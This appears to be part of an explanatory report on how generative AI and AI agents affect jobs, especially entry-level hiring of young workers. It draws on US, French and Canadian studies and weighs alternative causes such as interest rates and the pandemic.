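In this invented example, 50 people answer 2,000 customer cases a day. Of these, 1,200 are simple and take six minutes each, and the other 800 take 21 minutes each. If an agent takes over all the simple cases, it resolves 60% of the total but removes only 30% of the work, equal to 15 jobs, because the remaining cases take longer.

The company also needs people to check a sample of the agent's replies, correct its instructions when the refund policy changes, and find the cause of repeated mistakes, such as sending Norwegian customers to the Swedish returns page. If this takes five people, the team needs 40. The average case that reaches an employee now takes 21 minutes instead of 12, so the job is harder and probably more tiring. Novo Nordisk's medical writers and the engineers who direct coding agents have similarly moved from producing work to checking it.

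If a fifth of the team leaves every year, the company can shrink it from 50 people to 40 in twelve months without dismissing anyone, by not replacing the ten who leave. Their replacements would have started on the six-minute cases and learned the products, policies and usual exceptions from them. When the company hires again, a newcomer's first case will be one the agent couldn't solve. The company may also run short of good checkers in a few years, since people who have never written a refund decision will find it harder to spot a bad one.

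The Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research group, made a similar argument in a July 2025 report. It found AI can open up some jobs by lowering technical barriers, but make others harder to enter by removing junior tasks. The accounting firm PwC found that employers are asking for more senior skills in entry-level jobs, according to a June 2026 article in Fortune. PwC also found that companies that use AI heavily are adding staff faster than those least exposed to it. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a company that is already growing has more money to spend on AI.

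In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job postings covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for an "AI integrator", someone who builds the technology into the firm's work. They compared junior and senior employment at these firms with those at other firms. From early 2023, fewer people entered junior roles at the adopting firms.

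This is better evidence than a comparison of whole occupations, but a firm that hires an AI integrator may be reorganising for other reasons too. The data also cover headcount, not tasks, so they can't show whether the remaining staff spend more time checking. Danish research comes closer to answering that question. According to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), it found that AI reorganised people's tasks without any detectable average fall in pay or hours.

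### Young workers in the United States

Salesforce and Klarna employ a tiny share of the world's support staff. The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8% (Boesler, *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*). If all 4,000 posts that Salesforce cut had been American, they would have made up 3% of that fall. The count also doesn't show how much of the fall was due to AI rather than to companies moving call centres abroad.

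Researchers therefore compare many occupations. They first rate each one's exposure to AI, meaning how many of its tasks a language model could do or help with. Accountants, for example, have high exposure and nurses have low exposure. They then check whether employment has changed differently in the more exposed occupations. Brookings describes this approach in a review of the research.

The best-known of these studies is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by three Stanford economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

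They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms has grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In customer service, for instance, the number of older employees held steady or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

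The gap comes from employers hiring fewer newcomers. Young people in exposed jobs have not become more likely than other young people to leave or lose them. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and held up better where they use Claude to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at written, standardised knowledge, which recent graduates have, and worse at what people learn through practice. That would fit the invented support team, where the agent took over the cases that beginners could have answered from the manual.

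When an earlier version came out in 2025, Google economists blamed higher interest rates instead, according to a June 2026 Fortune article. That explanation now looks weak, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and barely changes when the researchers adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to rates.

Differences in education cast more doubt on the AI explanation. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to about nine points. Adding interest rates and remote work brings it to eight, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling to find work for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be reducing employment specifically in the jobs graduates take,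 in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which contain few very small firms. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

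### The missing white-collar jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer.

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are those employers would have had to add to reach the trend. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

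The total depends heavily on the assumed trend. No jobs would be missing if white-collar employment had been expected to grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier given an estimate twice as large. Levanon tried to estimate how many jobs finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services would have if generative AI had never arrived. A pre-pandemic trend can't quite show that, because it also leaves out the pandemic, the hiring boom that followed and the rise in interest rates. According to the November report, the end of the boom and the higher rates may explain part of the gap.

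Another reason for doubt is that these industries began cutting jobs well before AI could do much of their work, as Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) points out. The report's figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

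### France and Canada

The French results resemble the American ones. In an October 2026 study, the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris found that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. This gap of 20.8 percentage points narrows to 3.8 among people over 50, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. Hiring of young software developers fell by 42%. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss in the most exposed occupations at 75,000 permanent hires a year.

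However, the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. When fewer people leave, employers have fewer posts to refill, so hiring can drop sharply while the number of people in work hardly changes. It is hard to tell whether hiring or departures fell first. Employers may have stopped hiring because of AI, which made young employees afraid to leave, or nervous employees may have stayed for other reasons, which left fewer vacancies.

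The French researchers also looked at about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 said in early 2026 that they used AI intensively. Alliancy reports that hiring of young people at these firms had followed a weaker trend than at other firms since late 2022, but that their total employment had not fallen significantly by comparison. The difference in hiring appeared long before the survey, and the researchers don't know which firms were already using AI by then. Remote work also complicates the comparison, because firms that relied on it later adopted generative AI faster. These firms had to write down their procedures, which may have made the work easier to automate.

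Canadian data, by contrast, offer little evidence that AI is the main reason young people struggle to find work. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the most recent six. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main reason, the rate should have fallen more in the exposed jobs.

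The Canadian age group is wider than the American one and includes teenagers with jobs in shops and restaurants. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, says US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth also affected hiring. If these hit low-exposure jobs especially hard, they could hide an effect of AI on more exposed jobs. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs did fall, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

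An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that up to December 2025, employment had generally grown both in jobs exposed to AI and in those that weren't. The Bank of Canada, however, found that since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more difficulty finding work than those in less exposed ones, although workers in both groups lose or leave their jobs at about the same rate. Because that comparison starts before the pandemic, ChatGPT can't explain all of the difference.

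### Why the effect of agents is unknown

None of these studies measures agents. An occupation's exposure rating is the same whether a company gives its accountants a chatbot, builds a fixed workflow or lets an agent reconcile the books alone. The French survey of firms asked about generative AI in general. A related survey of some 7,000 French firms counts a firm as a user if its staff ask a chatbot to polish their emails. In that survey, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions such as administration.

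The timing suggests that agents caused little of the early decline. The American gap for young workers had reached 15% by July 2025. BNY had introduced its first digital employee for payments only that spring, and in March Goldman Sachs had not yet deployed agents across the firm. If AI caused most of that 15%, it probably did so through chatbots and coding assistants, or because employers hired less in the expectation that AI would improve. Agents could explain more of the widening since then, but better chatbots could also explain it.

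The effect of the business cycle is just as hard to remove. Comparing jobs that are more exposed to AI with less exposed ones cancels out a slump that hits both equally, but not one that hits office jobs harder than hospital jobs. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead, because firms may choose to adopt AI when they are already planning to cut costs or expand.

DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, adds that AI can replace some workers but also increase demand for labour by making others more productive. Salesforce's sales agents could increase demand if the leads they follow up bring in customers who need consultants. The new jobs might be in another department or at a client, so a study of support staff would not include them.
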